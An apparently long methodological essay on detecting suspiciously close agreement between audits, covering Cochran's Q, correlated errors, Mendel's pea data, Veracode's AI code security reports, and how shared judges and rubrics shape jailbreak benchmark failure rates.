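In 2006, researchers applied the left-tail test to 11,803 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes in the Cochrane Library, a collection of reviews of medical evidence. If the studies within each meta-analysis had the same true effect, and the chi-square distribution were accurate, 1% of the p-values would be below 0.01 and 10% below 0.10.

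| Left-tail p-value | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 118 (1%) | 143 (1.21%) |
| Below 0.10 | 1,180 (10%) | 1,004 (8.50%) |

There were fewer values below 0.10 than expected, probably because many of the trials really did differ, which makes Q larger. Real differences should make the most extreme values even rarer, so the 143 cases are a larger excess than they appear to be. Even so, most of them could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who picks a meta-analysis at random and finds a p-value just below 0.01 shouldn't assume that something is wrong with it.

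The researchers proposed 0.01 as the threshold for calling agreement extreme, to limit false alarms. They named possible causes besides chance: using the chi-square approximation where a simulation was needed, the choice of effect measure, correlated data, stratification by strong predictors of the outcome, bias, and fraud.

Stratified sampling is an innocent cause of a small spread, and audits could easily use it. Suppose every team tests 50 difficult requests, which fail 75% of the time, and 50 easy ones, which fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 40%, but no team can draw an unusually difficult mix by luck, so the sampling variance is about 0.0012, half of what the simple formula gives. If the five audits in the example had used these quotas, the left-tail p-value would rise from 0.0008 to about 0.003. That is still low, but a reviewer who overlooked the quotas would have overstated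 the evidence by reporting a p-value about a quarter of the correct one.

### What correlated errors do to Q

Correlated data are a more serious problem because they make the audits agree more closely while making their average less reliable. Suppose ten teams each report on 100 outputs, and every team's sample includes the same public batch of 50. If that batch contains unusually many failures, all ten rates will be too high. Half of each team's sample is the same, so the correlation between any two teams' errors, ρ, is 0.5.

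To see the effect on Q, let *e*ᵢ be the error of audit *i*, meaning its reported rate minus the true one. Each error has variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and colleagues expand Q into the squared errors of the individual studies minus the products of errors from different studies. With equal variances, this becomes

*Q* = (1/σ²) × [((*k* − 1)/*k*) Σ *e*ᵢ² − (1/*k*) Σ *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ]

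where the second sum runs over every ordered pair of different audits. Each *e*ᵢ² averages σ² and there are *k* of them, so the first part contributes *k* − 1. There are *k*(*k* − 1) products, each averaging ρσ², so the second part takes away (*k* − 1)ρ. The result is

expected *Q* = (*k* − 1)(1 − ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the expected value is the usual *k* − 1. For the ten teams, that value is 9, but the correlation between their errors lowers it to 4.5.

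Averaging ten audits normally cancels much of their error, because some are too high and others too low. Correlated errors tend to go the same way, so less of them cancels. The variance of the sum of the errors is *k*σ² plus ρσ² for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*

The variance of the mean failure rate across *k* independent audits is σ²/*k*. With ten audits and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so the true standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times the one calculated by assuming independence. At a failure rate of 40%, a reviewer who assumed independence would report a margin of error of about 3 points when the correct margin is about 7.

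More audits of the same kind wouldn't help much, because as *k* grows the standard error only falls toward σ√ρ, about 3.5 points here. Meanwhile, the low Q makes the results look more consistent, which would lead many readers to trust the average more.

### A bias common to every audit

Now suppose the audits share no outputs, but they do share a judge, and it counts ten harmless answers in every hundred as failures. Each reported rate is too high by the same amount, *b*. The average is too high by *b* as well, so the bias disappears from every difference in Q:

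(*y*ᵢ + *b*) − (*ȳ* + *b*) = *y*ᵢ − *ȳ*

With a perfect judge, the ordinary results of 36%, 39%, 41%, 44% and 47% would have been 26%, 29%, 31%, 34% and 37%. Q would have been about 3.4 instead of 3.0, only because chance variation is a little smaller at lower rates. Both values are normal for five audits, so Q can't be used to detect that the average is 10 points too high.

Sharing a batch of outputs lowered Q because each audit's standard error included the variation in that batch, but that variation couldn't make the audits differ from one another. The judge's bias didn't lower Q because it wasn't included in the standard errors. No test of spread could detect the bias, since it added the same amount to every result. Testing more outputs would reduce the standard errors without removing the bias, so people would become more confident in the wrong figure.

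Such a bias can be large. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions raised DeepSeek V3's harmful share by 20 points. If several audits had all used the new wording, their rates would all have risen by that much and could still have varied as chance predicts. A normal Q therefore can't rule out a shared instrument, so the reviewer has to examine the instrument itself.

### Fisher and Mendel's peas

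The best-known case of excess agreement is Gregor Mendel's 1866 report on crossing pea plants. Mendel's theory predicts that traits will appear in fixed ratios, such as three round seeds to one wrinkled seed. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, Fisher (1936) squared each result's distance from its predicted ratio, scaled the squares by their chance variation and added them up. The total should have been about 84, but it was 41.6. Fisher put the probability of a fit at least that close at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010) simulated the experiments a million times for *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* and got an even lower figure, about 2 in 100,000.

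Few of the experiments look suspicious alone. The largest, which followed three traits at once, had a total of 15.3 where 26 was expected, and Fisher accepted that this might happen once in twenty genuine trials. The case against the data came from adding many such results together. If a research group has published several independent sets of audit results, a reviewer can likewise add up their Q values and their degrees of freedom and test the combined result.

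Fisher also found that some of Mendel's results were close to a wrong value that Mendel expected, which is more damaging than a small spread because it is much less likely to happen by chance. To check whether a plant carried a hidden trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the trait among them. A carrier has a (3/4)^10 chance, or about 5.6%, of producing ten offspring that don't show the trait, in which case Mendel would have misclassified it as a non-carrier. Of 600 plants, about 222 should therefore have looked like non-carriers. Mendel overlooked this problem, so he expected 200, and he reported 201. Fisher calculated that a result this favorable to Mendel's expectation would occur by chance once in 29 trials. The same thing happened in a second experiment, and Fisher put the chance of the two together at 1 in 444.

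Fisher suggested that Mendel might have been the victim of "some assistant who knew too well what was expected". Alternatively, whoever sorted the seeds might have counted unclear ones in the theory's favor, though Fisher thought this couldn't explain the experiments in which whole plants were classified.

Pires and Branco offer an explanation without fraud, in which Mendel repeated any experiment whose result fitted badly and reported the better of the two attempts. Their model assumes he did this whenever the p-value for the fit was below a threshold, which they estimate at about 0.2. A badly fitting result is then published only if both attempts fit badly, so the share of published experiments with a p-value below 0.05 falls from 5% to 0.05², or 0.25%. Under this model, a total as low as Mendel's would occur about a third of the time.

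A modest habit of repeating disappointing experiments is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but it is less clear whether Mendel had this habit. Pires and Branco chose the threshold that best fitted the same data, and Mendel's paper gives both results for the one repetition it describes. His paper also mentions further experiments without giving their numbers, so the theory remains possible.

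Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that Mendel's results vary about as much as chance predicts. They include four plants that Mendel described as having unusually lopsided or unusually even seed counts, such as 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled. With these plants included and the data regrouped, the total is 86.2 or 90.6, depending on how they treat one experiment, and the expected total is 88. But the four plants, which Mendel had picked out as extremes, contribute about 41 to the total. The other 84 results add up to only 45 to 50, and I don't think four deliberately chosen exceptions can make up for their lack of variation.

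Their other, better objection is that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher shouldn't have treated them as independent. This would weaken the calculation, but probably not by much. Fisher compared the results with a theory rather than with their own average, so correlated errors would make the total more variable without lowering its expected value.

The disagreement continues. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, describe how another pea geneticist, Weeden, compared Mendel's data with results others had published since 1927. Those results didn't fit unusually well, so the biology of peas can't be the reason. Weeden also thought that Mendel had left out too little data to explain the fit, and favoured biased sorting of ambiguous plants or falsification by an assistant as the explanation. But the later experiments also confirmed Mendel's laws,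 so his theory was right even though his data may well have been too good. Similarly, excess agreement between audits gives a reviewer reason to doubt that they are independent, but it doesn't show that their shared figure is wrong.

### Few audits, and patterns noticed in advance

A reviewer of AI audits may have four degrees of freedom, compared with Fisher's 84. Von Hippel warns that the usual test often misses real heterogeneity when there are few studies, and the left-tail test has the same weakness. The table shows how often the left-tail test would detect errors with a correlation of 0.5 at the 0.01 threshold, assuming the audits are equally precise.

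| Number of audits | Expected Q if independent | Expected Q if correlated | Chance of detection | True standard error compared with the naive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 19 | 9.5 | 29% | 3.2 times |
| 30 | 29 | 14.5 | 51% | 3.9 times |

Ten audits with strongly correlated errors would therefore pass the test nine times out of ten. Even with a correlation of 0.9, five audits would pass more than half the time. Two audits of 100 outputs can't fail, because even a perfect match isn't rare enough to reach the threshold. If both have a true rate of 40%, for example, they will report the same percentage about 6% of the time. With so few audits, a reviewer will learn more by finding out whether the audits shared outputs or a judge than by calculating Q.

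The test can also raise false alarms if the reviewer runs it only after noticing that some results look alike. The p-value is valid only if whoever chose the audits didn't know their results. Suppose 20 independent teams each test 100 outputs from a system with a true failure rate of 40%. More than half the time, at least five of them will land within one point of 40%. If a journalist reported only those five, a reviewer who tested them would find a tiny p-value even though every team had worked independently and honestly.

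Searching many groups of audits causes the same problem. Among 200 groups with nothing wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one will have a left-tail p-value below 0.01. A reviewer who knows how many groups were searched can make a rough correction by multiplying the smallest p-value by that number. For the five audits at about 40%, the simulated value of 0.002 would become 0.4 after a search through 200 groups, which is no evidence that their spread is unusually small.

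Often nobody knows how many groups of audits a reviewer looked at before one stood out. In that case, the safest course is to treat the first p-value as a reason to investigate and to test the suspicion on other audits. The reviewer should write down which subjects, types of system and dates qualify, then collect every qualifying audit before looking at the failure rates. The original five audits should be left out of the test because their agreement prompted it.

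## Allowing for fixed test sets: the steady failure rate of AI-written code

In July 2025, the software security company Veracode reported that AI models had introduced a known security flaw in 45% of its coding tasks. A year later, with newer and much more capable models, the figure was 44%. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) also called security performance "remarkably consistent" across models. This consistency may well reflect how AI models write code. But every model faced the same 80 tasks in every round, and scores on a fixed set of tasks vary less by chance than the usual formula predicts. A reviewer who overlooks this may wrongly conclude that the scores are closer than chance would explain, or miss real differences between models.

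### Eighty tasks and one scanner

Each task is a single function with some of its code missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. In one example, the model has to fetch a user's record from a database. The safe way is to send the user's input separately from the database command, because pasting it into the command lets an attacker type in commands of their own. The prompt doesn't mention security, so the model has to choose the safe way on its own.

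This flaw is called SQL injection. The other three are weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (putting untrusted text into a web page, where it can run as code) and log injection (letting untrusted text into a program's log, where it can forge entries). Veracode wrote five tasks for each flaw in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), for a total of 80 tasks.

Veracode checks the code with its own scanner, which looks for flaws without running the code. Veracode excludes any code that doesn't compile and reports the security pass rate, the share of the remaining code that is free of the flaw. The average rate was 55% across more than 100 models in the first report and 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

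The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing these flaws, so it stands to gain from alarm about them. That is a reason to check the figures carefully, but not evidence that they are wrong.

### How much a score on fixed tasks should vary

Suppose a model has a chance *p*ᵢ of passing task *i*, and its average chance over all *n* tasks is *p̄*. The result on one task has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). If the results on different tasks are independent, the variance of the number of passes is the sum of these:

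Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = Σ*p*ᵢ − Σ*p*ᵢ²

The first sum on the right is *np̄*. The second equals *np̄*² + Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)², so

variance = *np̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance, and the second subtracts the variation in difficulty between tasks. The binomial formula allows for the chance that an auditor who draws new tasks gets an easy batch. When every model gets the same batch, that luck can't make their scores differ.

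A reviewer can estimate the standard deviation roughly by giving every task the pass rate of its flaw type. In July 2026 those rates were 83% for SQL injection, 87% for cryptography, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, which average about 49%. Over the four flaw types, *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) averages 0.122, so the correct standard deviation is √(0.122/80), or 3.9 percentage points. The binomial formula uses the average pass rate for every task and gives a larger figure, √(0.4925 × 0.5075/80), or 5.6 points.

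Even 3.9 points is probably too high, because tasks of the same type also differ in difficulty. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives pass rates of 62% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java. Allowing for language as well would lower the standard deviation to about 3.6 points.

Suppose that eleven identical models take the same test. Their Cochran's Q should average 10 with the right variance. With the binomial variance, it will average only 4.9, because the models' sharing a test makes their scores look suspiciously close. The left-tail test for excess agreement will then give a p-value below 0.01 about one time in eight instead of one in a hundred.

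The models' errors are correlated because every model is tested on the same tasks. Of the binomial variance of 31 squared percentage points, about 15 comes from chance variation specific to each model and 16 from the shared choice of tasks. The shared part is 51% of the total, so the correlation is 0.51, and 10 × (1 − 0.51) gives the same expected Q of 4.9.

Testing more models wouldn't remove the error that comes from giving them all the same 80 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of all tasks of this kind, the choice of tasks alone would give the average failure rate a standard error of about 4 points, however many models Veracode tested. Veracode chose the flaw types deliberately, so 4 points is only an illustration.

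In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to a given task every time. Each *p*ᵢ is then 0 or 1, and the two terms in the formula cancel. If the model passes 44 of the 80 tasks, it will score 55% on every run with the same tasks, settings and scanner, in any laboratory. Ten teams could independently report 55%, and their reports would contain no more information than a single report. A one-task difference between two such models would be real, but it might disappear on a different set of tasks.

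### When the same scores look uniform or varied

Veracode published all 20 scores from its October 2025 round. They ranged from 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 72% for GPT-5 Mini, with a mean of 56.6% and a standard deviation of 6.9 points. With the binomial variance, Q is about 29. If the models were equally good, its expected value would be 19, and chance would produce a value as high as 29 about 6% of the time. A reviewer using the usual 5% threshold would therefore find no significant difference between the models.

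The models clearly differ, though the binomial formula hides the difference. With the fixed-task variance, Q is about 58, a value chance would reach about once in 100,000 times. This calculation uses the first report's pass rates by flaw type, which average 48%, so some of those rates must be higher for these 20 models. Even if the two hard flaw types account for the whole increase, which raises the variance as much as is plausible, Q is about 41. Chance would exceed that about once in 400 times.

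Ten of the 20 models came from companies other than OpenAI, and Veracode remarked on how closely their scores clustered, from 49% to 59%. After correcting for the fixed test set, Q is about 6, where 9 is expected, and equally good models would score at least this close together about a quarter of the time. The uncorrected binomial variance gives a Q of only 3.0, with a left-tail p-value of about 0.04, which could lead a reviewer to suspect a problem. Veracode also separated out OpenAI's models after seeing that they did best, which makes the remaining scores look more alike than those of a group chosen in advance.

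For July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 68% and six of the eleven models between 50% and 53%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives 62% for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8. The last row of the table fills in the missing values by assuming 51.5% for each of the six models between 50% and 53%, and 57% for each of the remaining two.

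| Scores | Expected Q if equally good | Q with binomial variance | Q with fixed-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, all 20 models | 19 | 29 | 58 |
| October 2025, the ten not from OpenAI | 9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| July 2026, 11 models, partly filled in | 10 | 11 | 22 |

The exact values of the two 57% scores hardly matter, since anything from 54% to 61% would leave the corrected Q between 22 and 25. Q depends more on the pass rates by flaw type. If these eleven models did better than the published rates only on the hard flaws, Q would fall to about 17, a value that equally good models would exceed about 8% of the time. So July's eleven scores could look uniform under one formula and varied under the other, but the evidence that the models really differ is much weaker than for October 2025.

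### Why the average is near 50%

A model that passes every task on the two easy flaws and fails every task on the two hard ones will score exactly 50%. Most models are close to this, with pass rates above 80% on SQL injection and cryptography and below 20% on the other two flaws, so it isn't surprising that many score between 49% and 53%.

Veracode had reasons for choosing these four. They are all important, each allows both a safe and an unsafe solution, and its scanner can check for them. But nothing in those reasons makes two easy flaws and two hard ones the right mix for estimating how often AI writes insecure code in general. Dropping any one flaw changes the average a great deal:

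| Flaws included | Average pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| All four | 49% |
| Without log injection | 62% |
| Without cross-site scripting | 61% |
| Without SQL injection | 38% |
| Without cryptography | 37% |

The average could therefore have been from 37% to 62% if Veracode had chosen a different, equally defensible set of three flaws. By comparison, its headline rate rose by one point in a year. Keeping the same tasks is sensible for measuring change, and the low rate for cross-site scripting would be the same whichever other flaws were tested. But the overall level depends on which flaws are included, so 45% does not measure the share of all AI-written code that contains a flaw.

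The mix of easy and hard flaws also limits how much models' overall scores can differ. A model that passes 87% of the cryptography tasks can gain at most 13 points there, and because cryptography is a quarter of the test, that adds little more than 3 points to its overall score. Perfect results on both easy flaws would raise the average from 49% to about 57%, so a model has to do better on the hard flaws to score much higher.

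Some models have evidently improved on the hard tasks. GPT-5 Mini's 72% pass rate is about 58 of the 80 tasks, and only 40 tasks involve the easy flaws. If nearly all its code compiled, it must have passed at least 18 of the 40 hard tasks, or 45%, compared with an average of about 13% in the first report. So not every model is stuck on the hard flaws, and the overall score can show an improvement if there is one.

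### Why 49% becomes 56%

If all 80 tasks count equally, the overall pass rate has to be the average of the pass rates for the four flaw types. That average is 49%, but Veracode's headline figure for July 2026 is 56%. Some of its other breakdowns are also inconsistent with that figure. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no weighted average of the two can be 56%.

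Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that 99.9% of the code compiled, so compilation failures can't explain the gap in 2026. More likely, the figures cover different models. The eleven models on July's leaderboard must average between 54% and 57%, whatever the unreported scores are, so the headline may describe only the latest models while the breakdowns also include older ones.

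The next round, in October 2026, supports this. Veracode reported an average of 62%, and Vonk (2026) checked the arithmetic in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The 18 leaderboard scores average 62.1%, but the scores for the four flaw types average 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. Vonk could not reconcile these figures and noted that Veracode has not published the weighting behind its reported average.

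The published pass rates for the hard flaws were 18% and 12.6%, which average about 15%. But 18 models with an average score of 62% must pass at least 24% of the hard tasks, even if they make no mistakes on the easy ones. So either the tasks don't count equally or the breakdown covers other models too. If it covers every model Veracode has ever tested, there would have to be about 180 older models for 18 new ones averaging 62% to raise the average by flaw type from 49.25% to 50.4%. Rounding allows a range of about 125 to 310, but the estimate fits well with the more than 150 models Veracode had tested by spring 2026.

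If this is right, the breakdowns are running averages, and averaging accounts for most of their steadiness. Veracode marked three of the four flaw types as flat between July and October 2026 and reported that the pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%. With 180 older models in the average, the 18 new ones would have to pass perhaps 40% or more of the cross-site scripting tasks to produce that rise.

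Including earlier rounds can't explain the gap in the first report, because there were none to include. Its headline figure was 55%, while the flaw types averaged 48% and the languages 51%. Many older models wrote code that didn't compile, and leaving that code out could have given the easy flaws more weight. But about 60% of the remaining code would have had to come from the easy flaws to bring the average up to 55%. Veracode doesn't report whether this happened, and a reviewer would need its results for each model and task to check.

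The same uncertainty affects the claim that security hasn't improved. Veracode describes the 56% as an average across four rounds and more than 100 models. If 150 models have averaged 55%, adding eleven that all match GPT-5.5's 68% would raise the average to only 55.9%. A reviewer looking for change should compare the new models in each round. Their average was steady from October 2025 (56.6%) to July 2026 (between 54% and 57%), then rose to 62.1% in October 2026.

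### What the scanner and the tasks may have contributed

Veracode chose flaws that its scanner detects "with high accuracy" and relied on that accuracy instead of reviewing the results by hand. It gives no measured error rate for the 80 tasks. The scanner follows data from one function to another but doesn't account for the order in which statements run or which branches can be reached, so it could flag some code that is safe in practice.

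A scanner can make many mistakes and still produce a plausible overall failure rate. In a study from February 2026, only 65% of the reports from the scanner Semgrep and 61% of those from CodeQL matched the ground truth, although Semgrep's overall rate looked close to human judgment. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 programs contain a flaw. A scanner flags 40 programs, of which 26 are flawed and 14 are safe, and misses the other 14 flawed ones. Its overall rate of 40% is correct, even though more than a third of its reports are wrong.

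The study shows that a plausible overall rate doesn't mean a scanner is reliable. Veracode's scanner may not be equally unreliable, since it is a different product and checking for one known flaw in a short function should be easier than searching a whole program. But it probably makes similar mistakes in every round, which would help keep the rate steady. People could check a random sample of the stored code, including code the scanner passed, because checking only the flagged code would never reveal the flaws it missed.

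The tasks for the two hard flaws raise a more serious doubt, because they may not give the models enough information to write safe code. Sending input to a database separately from the command is a good choice whatever the input is. But for web pages and logs, the programmer has to know which data came from an untrusted source, and a single function usually doesn't show this. Veracode acknowledges that the models can't determine it from the code they see.

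A careful human programmer would also have to guess, or clean all the data just in case. The low pass rates for these flaws therefore partly measure how often a model takes that precaution without being asked. This is useful to know because people do ask for code without giving much context. But an AI tool that can read the whole project may do considerably better. And because every round leaves out the same information, pass rates would stay low even if models became much better at tracing data. Repeating the tasks with the surrounding code included would show whether the rates rise.

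A model can also pass without writing useful code. For example, code that never runs the database query can't introduce SQL injection. Veracode checked whether code compiled but not whether it worked, though it reviewed a small subset by hand and found that such passes were extremely rare.

### What the models may have contributed

Veracode attributes the steady rate to most models learning from much the same public code, which contains both safe and unsafe solutions and has changed little. It suggests that models do especially badly in Java because so much Java code dates from before programmers recognised SQL injection as a problem. These are hypotheses, but they fit the evidence that different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

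Fixed test sets would also explain why the pattern is the same within each type of flaw. In the first report, more than 100 models had average pass rates of 80% on SQL injection and 86% on cryptography, but only 14% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. A change in the task mix could move the overall average without altering any of these rates. The easy and hard flaws could be equally common in reality only if the scanner were badly wrong in opposite directions. I find that very hard to believe, although the missing context probably accounts for part of the gap.

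The differences between models are further evidence that the instrument doesn't force every score towards the same value. In October 2025, two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 72% (GPT-5 Mini) and 70% (GPT-5). OpenAI's non-reasoning model, gpt-5-chat, scored 52%. The 20-point gap between GPT-5 Mini and gpt-5-chat is more than three times the standard error of the difference, even with a generous allowance for chance. In July 2026, reasoning models still averaged higher than the others, at 56% compared with 51%.

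Veracode thinks the extra reasoning works like an internal code review. That seems plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the models also differ in training. Veracode also suggests that OpenAI may have taught its reasoning models more about security. The reviewer can be more confident that the scores reflect some difference between models than about its cause.

The October 2026 results also weaken the idea that the test can only produce rates near 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored 73%, one point above GPT-5 Mini's 72% a year earlier and well within chance variation. Veracode (2026) announced the 73% as a record, but gave the previous high as 68%. The rise in the average is more substantial, though Vonk points out that some of it may come from the change in the list of models, from 11 to 18, rather than from improvements in the same companies' models.

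### Other tests of AI-written code

If AI-written code in general had a failure rate of about 45%, other tests should find a similar rate. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study that gave four models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. Counting all other answers as failures gives a failure rate of 64% to 76%.

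Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also on Veracode's July leaderboard, with failure rates of 32% and 38%. They failed about twice as often on the other tests. Counting non-working code as a failure explains part of the difference, but it can't be the main reason, since at most 17% of the answers were incorrect. Most of the difference must come from variation in the tasks, the flaws and the judges.

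The security company Armis tested 18 models on 31 scenarios, including memory errors, file uploads and login systems. Even the most advanced models produced vulnerable code in over 30% of the scenarios, according to TechIntelPro. This looks close to GPT-5.5's 32% on Veracode's test, but it doesn't confirm a common rate. The two tests cover largely different flaws, and with only 31 scenarios, one model's rate could easily be off by 8 points through chance in the choice of scenarios.

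These studies also involve some commercial interests. The security company Checkmarx funded the first, though it says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions, and Armis sells security products. But the companies used different tasks, and their results differ too much for a shared test to explain why they all find frequent flaws.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in a research note that the pattern "cannot be dismissed as an artifact of methodology". This is true of the general finding that AI models often write insecure code when nobody asks for security, but not of a failure rate fixed at about 45%. That number depends on testing two easy flaws and two hard ones. It fell to 38% in Veracode's own October 2026 round, and two of the same models had failure rates of at least 64% on other tests.

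## Tracing shared judges and scoring rules

Veracode's rounds clearly share their tasks and scanner, because one company runs them all. Audits by separate teams may share just as much without their readers knowing it. The spread of the failure rates may not reveal this, so the reviewer has to go through each audit's methods and trace every part of the instrument to its source.

### A table of what the audits share

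The reviewer can start from the sheets already filled in for each audit and add where each part came from. The table has one row for each audit and columns for:

- the prompt list, with the study that first published it
- the judge model and its version
- the rubric, meaning the judge's written instructions, copied word for word
- the severity cut-off
- the coders' training, including any worked examples
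- the authors, and whether any of them helped to build another audit's instrument

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five public tests of whether AI models comply with harmful requests. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Part of the table for these tests, as the researchers ran them, would look like this:

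| Test | Judge model | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The response raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | The response scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | The response contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | The response doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing |
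| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | The response gives some level of answer |

Three of the five benchmarks use the same judge model, though their names don't show it. If HarmEval and StrongREJECT gave similar rates, the agreement could come from that model's blind spots, but not from a common cut-off, since they don't share one. A blank cell in the table isn't evidence of independence, because teams often leave out details they consider routine.

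### How rubrics and prompt lists spread

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) relies almost entirely on materials from earlier work. Its 50 harmful requests come from a version of AdvBench, a list published in 2023, that another team had shortened by removing near-duplicates. Its list of refusal phrases comes from the paper that introduced AdvBench. It also uses a rubric from StrongREJECT and a classifier from Huang and colleagues, whose rates of 0.89 and 0.31 came from very different numbers of attempts. Reusing materials is sensible because it saves work and makes results easier to compare. But a second team that chose AdvBench and StrongREJECT would have much the same instrument, even if the two teams had no contact.

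Audits that reuse a rubric also adopt its conventions. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, an unsure judge should "err on the side of giving higher scores", which biases each of these audits slightly towards finding failures. Audits that share a prompt list also share its gaps. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a practitioner described a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, most of which were rewordings of the same action. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Every audit that uses the same 100 prompts of this kind tests the same set of far fewer than 100 different things.

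Judges and scoring rules may also change when researchers reuse them. Nguyen and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT rubric on a different AI model, so the original accuracy checks no longer apply, and an earlier write-up of their experiments left a rescaling step out of the scoring equation. Different measures may also share a name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests, lists several "safety scores". One records whether a model leaked information, and another is a weighted average of medical criteria. The reviewer should therefore compare the actual instructions and calculations.

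### How judge errors pull failure rates together

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as failures, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly counts as failures. If a system's true failure rate is θ, the judge correctly counts TPR × θ of all outputs and wrongly adds FPR × (1 − θ). So

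observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

Suppose the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.3. Three systems with true failure rates of 10%, 30% and 50% will have observed rates of 35%, 45% and 55%. The spread falls from 40 points to 20 because every difference between systems is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.5 here.

With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift towards a middle value in accuracy scores. In the extreme case, where the judge's TPR equals its FPR, every system gets the same expected rate regardless of its true rate.

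This can shrink the measured differences between systems, but it can't make independently drawn audits agree more closely than chance allows, because sampling error doesn't shrink with the real differences. For example, true failure rates of 25%, 30% and 35% would be measured as 42.5%, 45% and 47.5%. With 100 outputs per audit, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the reviewer would probably see an ordinary amount of chance variation and could easily conclude that the systems fail equally often.

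The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, yet the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. If the judge kept these error rates, a first system that really failed 27% of the time and a second that failed 50% would both be reported at 46%. A judge's error rates do differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older model, Claude 2.1, whose distinctive way of responding safely was often mistaken for harm by two different judges.

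### From 96% to 3% with a different judge

Nguyen and colleagues show how far a judge can move a rate. They tested three older open models with the 50 requests, using several categories of test, and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a failure if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The classifier is a small model that learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. For the third method, a larger AI model applies the StrongREJECT rubric, which asks whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing. In one category of test, the failure rates were:

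| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Classifier | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Rubric-based AI judge | 2% | 6% | 0% |

An auditor who used only keyword matching would report that three models from different developers all fail about 96% of the time, while one who used only the rubric would report an equally consistent 3%. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 just restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

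If the rubric-based verdicts are right, only 4 of the 150 cases were failures, and keyword matching wrongly counted at least 140 of the other 146 as failures. Its true positive rate could then exceed its false positive rate by only about 4 percentage points, so even large differences between the models' true failure rates would have almost disappeared in the measured rates.

Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their rubric-based judge against independent labels. The three methods also differed in which response they chose when a request had several, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The classifier is also not simply a lenient judge. In another category it found no failures in any of the three models, while the rubric gave rates of 30%, 32% and 50%. A judge that misses every failure would also produce three rates of exactly zero, which look like perfect agreement.

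False positives do more damage when each item gets multiple attempts. If each item gets 50 responses and one failed response fails the item, a judge that wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses will wrongly fail almost 40% of items. When Nguyen and colleagues put each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times, keyword matching gave a failure rate of 100% and the rubric gave 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and got about 42%.

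In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six published judges against human labels on two datasets, of 400 and 330 responses. Five of the judges need a general-purpose AI model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that any differences between them would come from their procedures. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, matching 89.5% and 93.0%.

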